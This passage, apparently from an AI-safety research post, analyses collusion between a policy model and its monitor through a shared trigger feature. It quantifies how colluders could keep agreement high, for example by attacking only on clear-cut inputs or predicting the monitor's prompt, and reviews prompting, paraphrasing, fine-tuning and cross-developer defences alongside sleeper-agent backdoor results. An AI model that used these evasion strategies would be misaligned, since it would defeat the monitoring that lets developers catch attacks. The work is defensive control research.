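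The gap also stops two cautious models from repeatedly raising their cut-offs. If the monitor reads a 5, it can now infer with certainty that the policy's score is 6 and that the policy will attack. A defender who relies on small differences in reading therefore needs a steady supply of inputs in the middle of the scale.

The same problem appears in the example with 50 attacks and a c of 0.8. Suppose F is clearly present in 30 of the 50 tasks and borderline in the other 20, and the monitor agrees on half of the borderline ones. The defender then changes the monitor so that it disagrees on all 20. This lowers c to 0.6 for a policy that attacks on all 50 tasks, but c stays at 1 for a policy that attacks only on the 30 clear ones. The defender has removed 40% of the policy's opportunities but made the remaining attacks no riskier.

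This assumes that the policy can identify which inputs are clear to the monitor. It may not be able to, since an input that is clear to one model could be ambiguous to another. But if the models are closely related, the policy's own confidence may be a good guide to the monitor's.

### When no input is completely certain

Colluding models can do well even without a common part. Suppose each model scores every input on how strongly it shows F, and the two scores are normally distributed with a correlation below 1. Yu and Tan note that such scores have no common part. The policy attacks on the 1% of inputs it scores highest, and the monitor lets through either the 1% or the 5% of inputs that it scores highest itself.

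| Correlation between scores | c if the monitor lets through its top 1% | c if it lets through its top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.48 |

Widening the monitor's set from 1% to 5% makes up for most of the noise when the correlation is 0.9. The policy attacks when it scores an input very high, and the monitor usually scores that input high enough to pass the looser cut-off. As calculated earlier, letting through 5% of inputs only slightly reduces the monitor's performance in tests with planted attacks.

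A more selective policy does better still. If the policy attacks only on its top 0.1% and the monitor still lets through its top 5%, c rises above 0.99 at a correlation of 0.9, but only to about 0.67 at a correlation of 0.6. The policy then attacks a tenth as often, which may not matter if it needs only one successful attack. To deter such a policy, a defender would have to lower the correlation between the models' scores substantially, because blurring the readings near one cut-off would leave the highest scores in agreement.

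The colluders could not improve on these figures with a more elaborate rule based on the same kind of scores. *Non interactive simulation of correlated distributions is decidable* (De, Mossel and Neeman, 2017) describes a theorem by Christer Borell that covers this case. If each player must say yes with a given frequency, the players agree most often when each says yes above a fixed cut-off, even if they can combine many independent pairs of scores with the same correlation. If the normal model fits, this gives the defender a true maximum for c. Real scores may not follow that model, and could agree more closely on extreme inputs than normal scores would.

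### Agreement because both models are right

Two models can also agree without being alike. If F is an objective property of the input, a competent policy and a competent monitor will both usually recognise it, so their agreement will be high even if they come from different developers and make completely independent mistakes.

In the first table, when F is on 1% of inputs, cutting each model's error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises c from 0.50 to 0.91. The errors are independent in both cases, so c rises only because each model makes fewer of them. Real models also share some of their mistakes, which can push c higher.

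Extra evidence can also make two mediocre readers agree. Suppose F is present in 1% of inputs and 25 signs each indicate whether it is there. Each model misreads each sign 20% of the time, independently of its other readings and of the other model. If both rely on the same single sign, c is only about 0.22. If each takes a majority vote over all 25, its error rate falls to about 0.04% and c rises to 0.96.

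In the earlier example with random bits, taking a majority vote lowered agreement from 99% to 94%. Those bits were independent of each other, so many of the votes were close. The 25 signs, by contrast, all reflect the same underlying fact, so they usually point the same way and the vote is rarely close. The theorem that longer strings do not increase maximal correlation doesn't apply here because it assumes independent pairs of observations. Many features of a text are likely to be more like the signs, because the words and structure of a passage tend to reflect the same subject or purpose.

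A defender therefore gains little from a monitor that differs from the policy only in making independent mistakes. Making the monitor worse at recognising F would lower c, but might also make it worse at recognising attacks, since both depend on understanding the task. A more useful monitor would read inputs just as competently but draw the boundary of F in a different place. That is possible when F is a matter of judgement, such as whether a passage counts as formal, because two competent readers can reasonably apply different standards. It is much harder when F has a definite answer that both models can work out.

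## Changing the monitor's prompt

The easiest way to try to make a policy and its monitor read F differently is to give the monitor a different prompt. Their prompts already differ even when both are copies of one model, since one does the task and the other judges the work.

Copies of one model can disagree when their jobs differ. *RankAlign* (2025) describes a generator-validator gap, in which a model gives one answer when producing it and a conflicting one when judging candidate answers. Some of this disagreement is harmless. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) notes that a good judge should accept both "heart attack" and a rarer name for the same condition, but a writer would mostly use the common one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) lists other causes: recognising a name is easier than recalling it, and checking a solution is often easier than finding one. These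 causes probably matter less for collusion, because both copies see the input and only need to recognise F.

There is better evidence that one model can rely on different features depending on the question. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for each river's length. The models' comparisons often contradicted their own figures, even though following those figures would have given more correct answers. The comparisons depended partly on which item came first, how famous each item was and which words usually appear near its name. For the smallest models, these cues predicted the comparisons better than the figures did.

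The 32-billion-parameter models tended to follow their figures when the two values were far apart, but the size of the difference hardly mattered for the one-billion-parameter models. Copies of a strong model may therefore be most consistent on clear inputs, which are the ones a cautious policy would choose. None of this work measures c for two copies, so a defender should assume c starts high.

### Moving a threshold or changing the features

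A new prompt can affect a judgement in two ways. It can change how much evidence the model needs before it answers yes, or it can change which features of the input count as evidence. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human observers, separates the threshold for saying yes from sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas. If a model flags a share h of harmful items and a share f of harmless ones,

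sensitivity = z(h) − z(f)

threshold = −(z(h) + z(f))/2,

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A positive threshold means that the model is reluctant to flag.

Moving the monitor's threshold for F changes its reading only of inputs that score near the threshold. If the monitor scores inputs from 1 to 10 and its threshold rises from 5 to 7, it stops reading F as present in inputs that score 5 or 6 but still reads F as present in those that score 9. Changing which features the monitor uses to judge F can turn a 9 into a 3, so only this kind of change can alter its reading of inputs that both models read with confidence.

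Changing which features the monitor weighs can lower c much more than changing its threshold. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, c was above 0.99 for the most selective policy. Raising the monitor's threshold until it lets through 2% of inputs instead of 5% lowers c only to about 0.98. Making the monitor weigh different features, so that the correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.6, lowers c to about 0.67.

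The experiments below measured judgements of harm or answers to test questions, not how models read a trigger. A prompt that makes a monitor stricter about harm may raise its detection rate d without affecting c.

### Rewording the instruction

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had models decide whether to flag items from existing safety tests. About half the items were harmful. For four small open models and three of the tests, Hu also reworded the instruction and, separately, swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". The table gives false-alarm and miss rates for two of the tests, Ethics (descriptions of moral and immoral actions) and WildGuard (harmless and harmful requests to a model).

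| Model and test | Original prompt (false alarms / misses) | Reworded | Letters swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Ethics | 100% / 0% | 93% / 3% | 42% / 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildGuard | 68% / 21% | 45% / 24% | 36% / 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Ethics | 12% / 47% | 12% / 51% | 20% / 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WildGuard | 12% / 27% | 13% / 30% | 6% / 33% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Ethics | 26% / 6% | 30% / 6% | 4% / 46% |
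| Gemma-2-9B, WildGuard | 25% / 12% | 30% / 7% | 6% / 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B, Ethics | 3% / 80% | 6% / 50% | 73% / 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B, WildGuard | 5% / 33% | 17% / 24% | 31% / 9% |

Rewording the prompt barely affected Qwen and Gemma but had large effects on Llama and OLMo. On the third test, XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama's false alarms fell from 97% to 49%. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the more common kind of error stayed the same. The exception was on XSTest, where OLMo went from mostly missing harmful items to mostly raising false alarms.

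More capable judges are also sensitive to wording. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 prompts with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each one to judge six models' answers to 400 requests. Sonnet judged 13.3% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful with one prompt and 37.5% with another. Even between prompts with the same structure and the same framing of the judge's role, the share of answers judged harmful differed by up to 20.1 percentage points.

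Much of this variation looks like a shift in the threshold for calling an answer harmful. For the four models whose rates varied most, the third wording in each group of three always produced the highest rate. The rates also varied most where harm is debatable. On average, Sonnet judged 17.5% of copyright answers and 15.0% of cybercrime answers harmful, but its rate varied across prompts by 39.6 points for copyright and only 3.5 for cybercrime. Zhang attributes the copyright result to real ambiguity, such as whether paraphrasing a protected text does harm. The cybercrime figure doesn't prove that Sonnet judged each answer the same way under every prompt, because verdicts that change in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall rate.

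*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) provides similar evidence from a much smaller experiment. It compared two equivalent prompts on ten questions, with 20 trials per question, and found that the second made verdicts less consistent, particularly on questions that were already borderline under the first. By contrast, *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports that scores were well correlated when a safety-scoring prompt was paraphrased. This is compatible with Zhang's result, because scores would still correlate well if one wording made them all stricter by the same amount.

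Some reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six sets of questions with 12 prompt templates. On one set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28, when the researchers scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation fell to 0.005 when another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

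However, accuracy can stay stable while the answers to individual questions change. When people checked a sample of the answers, only 73% of questions had the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. The figure was 86% for the science questions, which Gemma-2 usually got right, and 52% for a much harder set. For collusion, agreement on individual inputs matters more than average accuracy.

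Hua and colleagues also removed the variation by adding a judge, which raises the question of how stable judges are. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges from six providers on 880 items. Each judge saw every item twice under one wording and twice under another, so the researchers could subtract its disagreement with itself under the same wording from its disagreement across wordings. They also allowed only a small, fixed set of answers, which rules out most of the scoring problem. Rewording reduced agreement on all four kinds of task, and on two the loss exceeded the threshold they had set for practical importance. Within a model family, size did not predict stability.

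How much the prompt's wording matters therefore depends on the measure. Rewording can have little effect on average accuracy for questions with definite answers and still change many verdicts on debatable ones. The changes are concentrated on debatable inputs, which is bad for a defender because a cautious policy would avoid those inputs anyway.

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) studied the internal representations of models with up to four billion parameters. Prompts with the same meaning started with similar representations that moved further apart as the models processed them. In most of the models, the template explained more of the variation in the correct answer's score than the question did. In that analysis, a template raises or lowers the score on every question alike, which is more like moving a threshold than changing how a model reads particular inputs.

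### Changing the answer format

In Hu's experiment, swapping the letters changed which kind of error was more common in four of the 12 combinations. These were Gemma and OLMo, each on Ethics and WildGuard. Gemma favoured the first letter and OLMo the second, whatever the letter meant. The formulas above, applied to Hu's rounded rates, show that the thresholds in these four cases moved by 0.8 to 2.7, while sensitivity changed by no more than about 0.4. Each model separated harmful from harmless items about as well after the swap as before, but the swap greatly changed how often it answered "flag".

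Llama behaved differently. Its sensitivity on WildGuard was about 0.3 with the original prompt, 0.8 with the reworded one and 1.5 with the letters swapped. The original format apparently kept the model from using much of what it could recognise. Summary rates can't fully separate the two effects, because a model might rely on different features and still make the same number of mistakes.

A model's preference for one letter affects how it reports a verdict, but doesn't necessarily change how it reads F. A colluding monitor could recognise F correctly and still flag the attack because it prefers the letter for "flag". That would disrupt collusion, but the same preference would produce false alarms on harmless work.

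Rewording a prompt has a larger effect when the prompt asks for a rating than when it asks for a choice. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' experiment, rewording reduced each judge's agreement with itself most when judges rated the coherence of a summary from one to five. The reduction was roughly three times as large as on the next most affected task, and coherence rating was still the most affected task after the ratings were grouped into two categories. Judges also disagreed with each other most on this task, so asking for ratings may increase disagreement but make the monitor less reliable.

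### Changing the criteria

Changing the monitor's criteria for harm could have a larger effect than rewording its prompt, because the criteria determine what the monitor looks for. A monitor that checks whether a program sends data anywhere unexpected has to examine different details from one that checks whether the program does what the user requested. It is uncertain whether this would change how the monitor reads F, since the developer does not know F and can only change the criteria.

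All 12 of Zhang's prompts used the same definition of harm, so they do not test this. But half changed the procedure by telling Sonnet to break each answer into claims and assess them one at a time. Sonnet judged 10.7% of answers harmful with these prompts and 13.6% with those that asked for an overall judgement, a much smaller difference than some rewordings produced.

Instructions about how to reason can change which features a model uses. When Lehmann and colleagues prompted Qwen3 models to think before comparing two items, accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and the comparisons matched the models' own figures more often by nearly the same amount. This improvement has a drawback for a defender, because a monitor that relies on the same knowledge in every context is more likely to agree with a policy that shares it.

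A more obvious problem with narrow criteria is that the monitor can miss harmful items. ShieldGemma, one of the dedicated safety models that Hu tested, applies a policy covering only four types of harm. It raised false alarms on 3.8% of harmless items but missed 50.2% of harmful ones. Its developers trained it to detect harm, so the result is only a rough guide to how a narrow prompt would affect a general model.

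Criteria also work only if the monitor follows them. A colluding monitor already ignores its instruction to flag harm whenever it reads F as present, and it may ignore an instruction about which details to consider when it looks for F.

### Changing what the monitor sees

Leaving out part of the task, or having another program rewrite it, could lower c even on inputs where both models would otherwise be confident, because the monitor cannot read F from information it never receives. A paraphrase may remove F if it lies in the wording, but an accurate paraphrase will preserve F if it lies in the subject matter. In that case, the policy's work may also reveal F even if the developer withholds the task.

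In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) measured how 23 models responded to rewritten test items. On a broad multiple-choice test, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 points for changing sentence structure. Some of the loss may come from rewrites that damaged the questions. In one published example, the rewriting model changed Abraham Maslow's "hierarchy of needs" to "ladder of necessities", which is not the name of his theory.

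When questions were rewritten, larger models lost more accuracy on the multiple-choice test (a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss), but less on a reading test (−0.47) and a medical one (−0.67). The smallest models scored so low on the original multiple-choice questions that they had little accuracy to lose, which weakens the first result. Among the Qwen3 models, the 4-billion-parameter version lost 9.7 points and the 235-billion-parameter version lost 9.4. These results don't justify expecting stronger monitors to be more or less sensitive to rewriting.

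Small errors in the text may disturb a model more than a careful paraphrase. In a 4-billion-parameter model that Liu and Chu examined, typing errors shifted the internal representation most, then odd spacing and punctuation, then paraphrases. A developer could add such errors to the monitor's copy of the task, but should leave the policy's work intact, since changing a single character in a program can create or hide a flaw.

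The developer can also choose how much of the policy's reasoning to show the monitor. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes that longer explanations make a monitor more likely to reject work, including correct work, without necessarily making it worse at telling good work from bad. That would change the monitor's threshold for harm. Withholding the explanation might still lower c if the explanation contains hints of F that the task alone does not.

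Hiding information from the monitor can be worthwhile even if it makes the monitor worse. Suppose it lowers c from 0.95 to 0.3 and d from 0.9 to 0.6. A colluding policy's chance of success then falls from about 96% to 58%. However, a policy acting alone would succeed 40% of the time instead of 10%, so the developer loses protection if the two models were never colluding.

### Robust monitors and predictable prompts

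A developer wants a monitor that recognises a serious attack however its prompt is worded. Improving this robustness may also make the monitor's reading of F more stable across prompts. The developer needs a prompt that disrupts the reading of F without harming detection, but can directly test only the effect on detection.

A policy that can predict the monitor's prompt can adjust for its effects. If the two are copies, the policy may be able to predict the monitor's reading from how it would read the same input under that prompt. It could then attack only on inputs that have the same reading under every likely prompt. If readings of F were as stable as the answers Hua and colleagues checked, and the policy could identify the stable ones, it would lose only about a quarter of its opportunities to attack. Choosing the prompt at random would make it harder to predict, but would not help with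 inputs that the monitor reads the same way under all the prompts.

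## Fine-tuning the monitor

Prompting a monitor doesn't change its weights, so a monitor that shares a base model with the policy still has the same mechanism for recognising F. Fine-tuning can change that mechanism. A developer could fine-tune the monitor in three ways, which use different training examples and affect collusion differently.

| Training | Examples | Effect on collusion | Effect on detection rate (d) |
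|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Attacks and harmless work with correct verdicts | May change c by accident | Should rise |
| Relabelling | Inputs with deliberately altered labels for a chosen feature | Lowers c if the chosen feature is F | Should hold if the training also includes correct verdicts |
| Invariance | The same work with and without an irrelevant feature, and one verdict for both | May leave c unchanged, but the reading stops affecting the verdict | Should hold if the feature really is irrelevant |

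### Ordinary training on attacks

Ordinary training has no labels about F, so any change in how the monitor reads F is a side effect, and side effects of training can be large. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), fine-tuning made models more harmful in every combination of model and training data. The size of the change also depended on the random seed, the starting number for a computer's random choices. One small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 after the same training with different seeds. These scores are averages, so they show that behaviour changed but not whether two copies would classify the same input differently.

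Ordinary training can also weaken collusion directly. If some of the training attacks happen to carry F, a colluding monitor approves them, and the training corrects it. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how many such examples this takes. The researchers trained models to respond to triggers made of random words, for instance by switching language. They then trained the models on ordinary text in which 1% of passages contained one trigger followed by a normal continuation. Twenty training steps, which included about 200 passages with the trigger, were enough to suppress it. The same training on text without triggers left the triggers working.

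A rare trigger protects the colluders because few of the monitor's training attacks would contain it. Among 10,000 attacks placed at random, about 100 would contain a trigger found in 1% of inputs, and about 10 would contain one found in 0.1%. None would contain a trigger that occurs only in real use.

### How far copies of one model drift apart

Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when equally good models give different answers to individual cases. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) gives a formal definition. If R is a model's error rate, a problem has predictive multiplicity when some model φ satisfies

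R(φ) − R(φ_best) ≤ ε

for a small ε, yet disagrees with the best model on at least one case.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun proposed two measures of how much good models disagree. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that can change when a developer replaces the best model with one other good model. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one good model disagrees with the best. *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020) quotes their results for COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records. If the developer accepts 1% less accuracy, discrepancy exceeds 17% and ambiguity is 44%. Discrepancy is therefore the limit on how many predictions a single replacement monitor can change, and the developer reaches it only by searching for the model that disagrees most.

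Disagreement can also be very uneven. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) found that, in a set of records on violent offences, models with nearly equal accuracy gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-Americans but only 37.2% of white people. This is another reason to measure c rather than overall agreement.

In the best-known experiment on language models, also from 2019, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another (*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*). The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small added classifier. On familiar kinds of sentence, all of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. They were then tested on pairs such as "the doctor visited the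 lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on pairs of this type ranged from 0% to 66%.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the more successful of these copies used sentence structure, while the others mostly compared the words and ignored their order. The groups therefore differed in the features they used, not just in their thresholds. Both strategies fit the training data well enough, so chance decided which one a copy learned.

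More recent results also show that agreement varies widely between tasks. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds per task. Two copies trained with different seeds agreed on about 98% of judgements about whether a review was positive, 95% of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and 68% of questions about cause and effect. Accuracy on the cause-and-effect task also varied greatly between seeds, so some of the disagreement came from copies that had learned the task badly.

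These figures can be converted into a rough value for c. If two copies each read F as present in a share a of inputs and disagree on a share D of all inputs, then

c = 1 − D/(2a).

For a feature present in half of all inputs, the agreement on yes-or-no questions would give a c of about 0.95, still above the 0.89 that the cautious policy needed in the earlier example. Each copy also repeated more than four-fifths of the other's mistakes on those questions, so changing the seed did little to make their errors independent.

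Evidence on larger models is scarce. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) explains that researchers rarely compare several seeds because fine-tuning large models is expensive. The older results may also overstate how much fine-tuning would change a modern monitor. BERT had to learn its task during fine-tuning, but a modern base model may already recognise F beforehand, and training on attacks could barely change that ability.

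### Conditional behaviour that survives training

A monitor's habit of approving attacks when it reads F as present is a conditional behaviour. The best-known evidence that such behaviour can survive further training comes from the "sleeper agent" experiments of 2024. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes them, researchers trained models with a loss that depended on a feature of the prompt:

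L(x) = L_helpful(x) if the feature is absent

L(x) = L_deceptive(x) if the feature is present.

The models learned to write secure code when the trigger was absent and deliberately flawed code when it was present. Training on good examples, on human ratings and on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour all failed to remove the flaws, probably because a model that behaves well whenever the trigger is absent gives the training nothing to correct.

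*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training models on inputs that provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more accurately. In a colluding pair, such training could raise c.

Later work found that conditional behaviour can also arise unintentionally. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which is known to make models misbehave in unrelated conversations. They then trained the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. Afterwards, the models could pass the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original code data.

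Mixing the harmless examples in from the start had a similar effect. When 20% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary test questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt asked for a code-like format. Further training often reduces the misbehaviour even when the cue is present, but a developer who tests only with ordinary prompts could wrongly conclude that the misbehaviour has gone.

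Training can also change how a model responds to a trigger without changing how it reads the trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B could keep recognising a trigger after later training had replaced the action tied to it. A monitor in that state would still read F as present but would inspect the work anyway, so the collusion would fail for as long as the new response lasted.

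### Relabelling a chosen feature

To change the reading itself, a developer can pick a feature that might be F and train the monitor to draw its boundary somewhere else. The developer collects inputs, gives some of them altered labels, and asks the monitor whether each has the feature. A simple loss is

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(r(x) | x) − λ Σ log p_θ(v(w) | w),

where θ stands for the numbers inside the network. The first sum covers the inputs x, with r(x) as the label the developer wants. The second covers attacks and harmless work w, with v(w) as the correct verdict. Each term is large when the monitor gives the wanted answer a low probability, and λ sets how much weight goes to keeping the monitor good at its job.

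The developer may not need to alter many labels to deter a cautious policy. If c is 0.95 and the monitor learns to read F as absent in a random 10% of the inputs where it used to read F as present, c falls to about 0.86, below that policy's threshold of 0.89.

Reversing every label would be a mistake. If F is present in 1% of inputs, a colluding monitor would then read it as present in the other 99% and let nearly every planted attack through.

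Fine-tuning can make a model behave differently on inputs with a chosen feature without changing its behaviour on others. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes small models trained to accept a user's wrong suggestion only when a chosen feature is present. They accepted it in nearly every such case, and their accuracy on other prompts stayed at about 88%. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) used the same technique for purposes a developer might want, such as access control, and found no loss of general reasoning ability. Later fine-tuning preserved some of these behaviours and weakened others, depending on the later training data, so relabelling should come last or be repeated after other training.

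Both experiments attached a new response to an easily recognised feature. Relabelling has to change the recognition itself, which is harder to verify. A colluding monitor might learn to give the new answer when asked about F but still use its old reading when deciding whether to be lenient.

If the policy knows the new boundary, it can avoid the inputs that the monitor now reads differently, as it could with a predictable prompt. The developer should therefore keep the altered labels from the policy.

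### Training for the same verdict

Invariance training doesn't try to make the models disagree about F. It teaches the monitor to reach the same verdict whether or not a feature is present, so that its reading has no influence. The developer takes a piece of work x, makes a version x′ that differs only in the feature, and records the monitor's verdict v(x) on the original before training begins. The loss is

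L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(v(x) | x′).

For this purpose, the pairs need to contain attacks. A colluding monitor approves harmless work whether or not F is present, and an honest monitor usually does too, so training on pairs of harmless work would correct almost nothing.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used this method to make models ignore misleading text around a request. On one test, the share of harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. They also tried a version that matches the model's internal activations, rather than its answers, on the two prompts. It worked about as well against flattery of the user's opinions but less well against harmful requests.

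*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer parallel to F. The researchers took three models that had learned to misbehave when a particular instruction appeared, and trained them to answer as they did without it. This cut the misbehaviour to nearly zero, and also reduced it when the instruction was paraphrased or given indirectly. However, the researchers knew the trigger, which a defender facing collusion would not.

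Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that models trained to match whole answers often stopped mentioning a misleading cue in their reasoning even when it still changed their answer. A monitor trained this way could similarly stop mentioning F while F still affected its verdict.

Imran and colleagues' alternative matches only how often a behaviour occurs. For a monitor, the behaviour would be approving the work. If the monitor approves a share p of its attempts on one input and a share q on the reference input, each attempt earns a reward of

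−(p − q)(T − p),

where T is 1 for approval and 0 for a flag. When p is higher than q, flagging earns more than approving, so the training pushes p down towards q. The method doesn't require a version of the input with the feature removed, which would help if F is spread through the whole text. It also largely preserved the models' mentions of the cue.

Invariance training can make collusion worse if the reference verdict is lenient. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, gave models one of four faults and then applied both answer matching and activation matching. The table shows the average change in how often each fault appeared, in percentage points.

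| Fault | Matching answers | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Broad misbehaviour learned from narrow harmful data | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Relying on an irrelevant feature | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Agreeing with users' mistakes | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Agreement with mistakes increased because these models were already agreeable on many of the reference prompts, and the training spread that behavior to other prompts. This is less of a problem for a monitor if F is rare, because few of its reference inputs will contain F. The developer also knows the correct verdict on any attack it planted, so it can discard pairs in which the monitor judged the reference input incorrectly. Irpan and colleagues used a similar filter.

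The third row is less encouraging because relying on an irrelevant feature is the fault most like collusion on F. Neither change in that row was statistically significant. Africa and Mani did not test scheming, but they expect it to be a coherent fault, which is the kind this training tends to strengthen.

### Features the defender has not thought of

The main objection to both relabelling and invariance training is that a developer can apply them only to features it has listed, while the colluders can choose from an enormous number. There is no good answer to this for relabelling. For invariance training, one possible answer is that a model trained to ignore many irrelevant features may learn to ignore unlisted ones too.

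Several of these experiments provide some support for the reply. Imran and colleagues trained models to ignore one kind of misleading cue and tested them on five others. On Llama 3.1 8B, both rate matching and answer matching reduced the influence of the other cues. On GPT-OSS 20B, rate matching reduced their influence on average, but answer matching did not, mainly because it made the model much more sensitive to one of them.

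Bouger and colleagues found similar transfer between triggers. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the trigger for German also suppressed the one for French, as did removing the triggers that changed the text to capitals or lower case. Triggers that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant and then remove their own triggers to try to weaken unknown ones. Transfer seemed to depend on whether the removals changed similar parts of the network. It might help that all triggers for collusion would produce the same response, leniency. However, the experiment did not test monitors or triggers that are natural features of a text.

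Transfer can also do harm. When Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma-3-27B to stay calm after repeated rejection, its rate of complying with disguised harmful requests rose from 0.49 to 0.87. The model had apparently learned to keep engaging when it should have refused.

The choice of changes also limits what broad training can cover. A paraphrase preserves any F that lies in the meaning, so a monitor can be lenient on both versions and already satisfy the loss. Training on paraphrases would then leave its leniency in place. Only changes that add or remove F can weaken F's influence, and the developer doesn't know which changes those are.

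Colluders might also use a feature that matters for judging harm as their trigger. A monitor that ignored such a feature would miss attacks, so invariance training would lower d along with the chance of collusion. Broad training therefore covers some unlisted features, mostly those that resemble the listed ones and are irrelevant to the verdict.

### Costs to general ability

The measured losses of general knowledge are small. Gautam and colleagues found almost no change in scores on two standard ability tests, and Irpan and colleagues found that answer matching did not reduce accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test.

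The losses in judgement are larger. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 75.5% of harmless requests that looked dangerous after answer matching, compared with 88.3% after activation matching. However, it also answered 38.1% of harmful requests after activation matching, compared with 5.7% after answer matching. In a monitor, the kind of caution seen after answer matching would probably raise the false-alarm rate.

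Africa and Mani found the opposite problem. Their models' average score on a separate test of compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and the score increased in 489 of 494 runs. None of these experiments measured how well a trained monitor detects attacks, so a developer would have to measure d again after each round of training.

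## Using a monitor from a different training run or developer

Instead of fine-tuning the policy's base model to make the monitor, a developer can train a separate base model or use one from another company. It is hard to say how differently the two models would then read an input, because research on separately trained models mostly compares their mistakes on test questions. Comparing mistakes is more informative than measuring overall agreement, since two good models agree on most questions just by answering them correctly, but it still provides only a proxy for c.

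### Measuring shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest measure, which is how often two models pick the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. If a question has four options and each model picks a wrong one at random, they match a third of the time.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a measure that covers every question but gives no credit for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They call it chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

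CAPA = (A_obs − A_exp)/(1 − A_exp).

A_obs is the observed agreement. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products, and it then averages the sums over all questions. A_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models:

A_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)k,

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and k is the average of 1/(number of options − 1). A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. For example:

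- Two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, so independent errors would make them agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.
- If they actually agree on 95%, CAPA is (0.95 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.72.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measure correlated wrong-answer agreement between two models. They take the questions that at least one model got wrong and calculate the fraction on which both gave the same wrong answer. They then correct for chance, taking into account that some wrong options attract most models.

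These measures can give very different figures for the same pair of models. Suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions and each gets 10 wrong. Five of the questions they get wrong are the same, and on four of those five they choose the same wrong option.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both are wrong | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| CAPA | (0.89 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813) | 0.41 |
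| Correlated wrong-answer agreement, before correcting for chance | 4/15 | 0.27 |

### How often separately trained models err together

Kim and colleagues used answers from two public leaderboards, with models mostly from 2024 or earlier. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions, and the figures were 60% and 33%. Even models that erred independently would agree more often than random choice predicts, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest.

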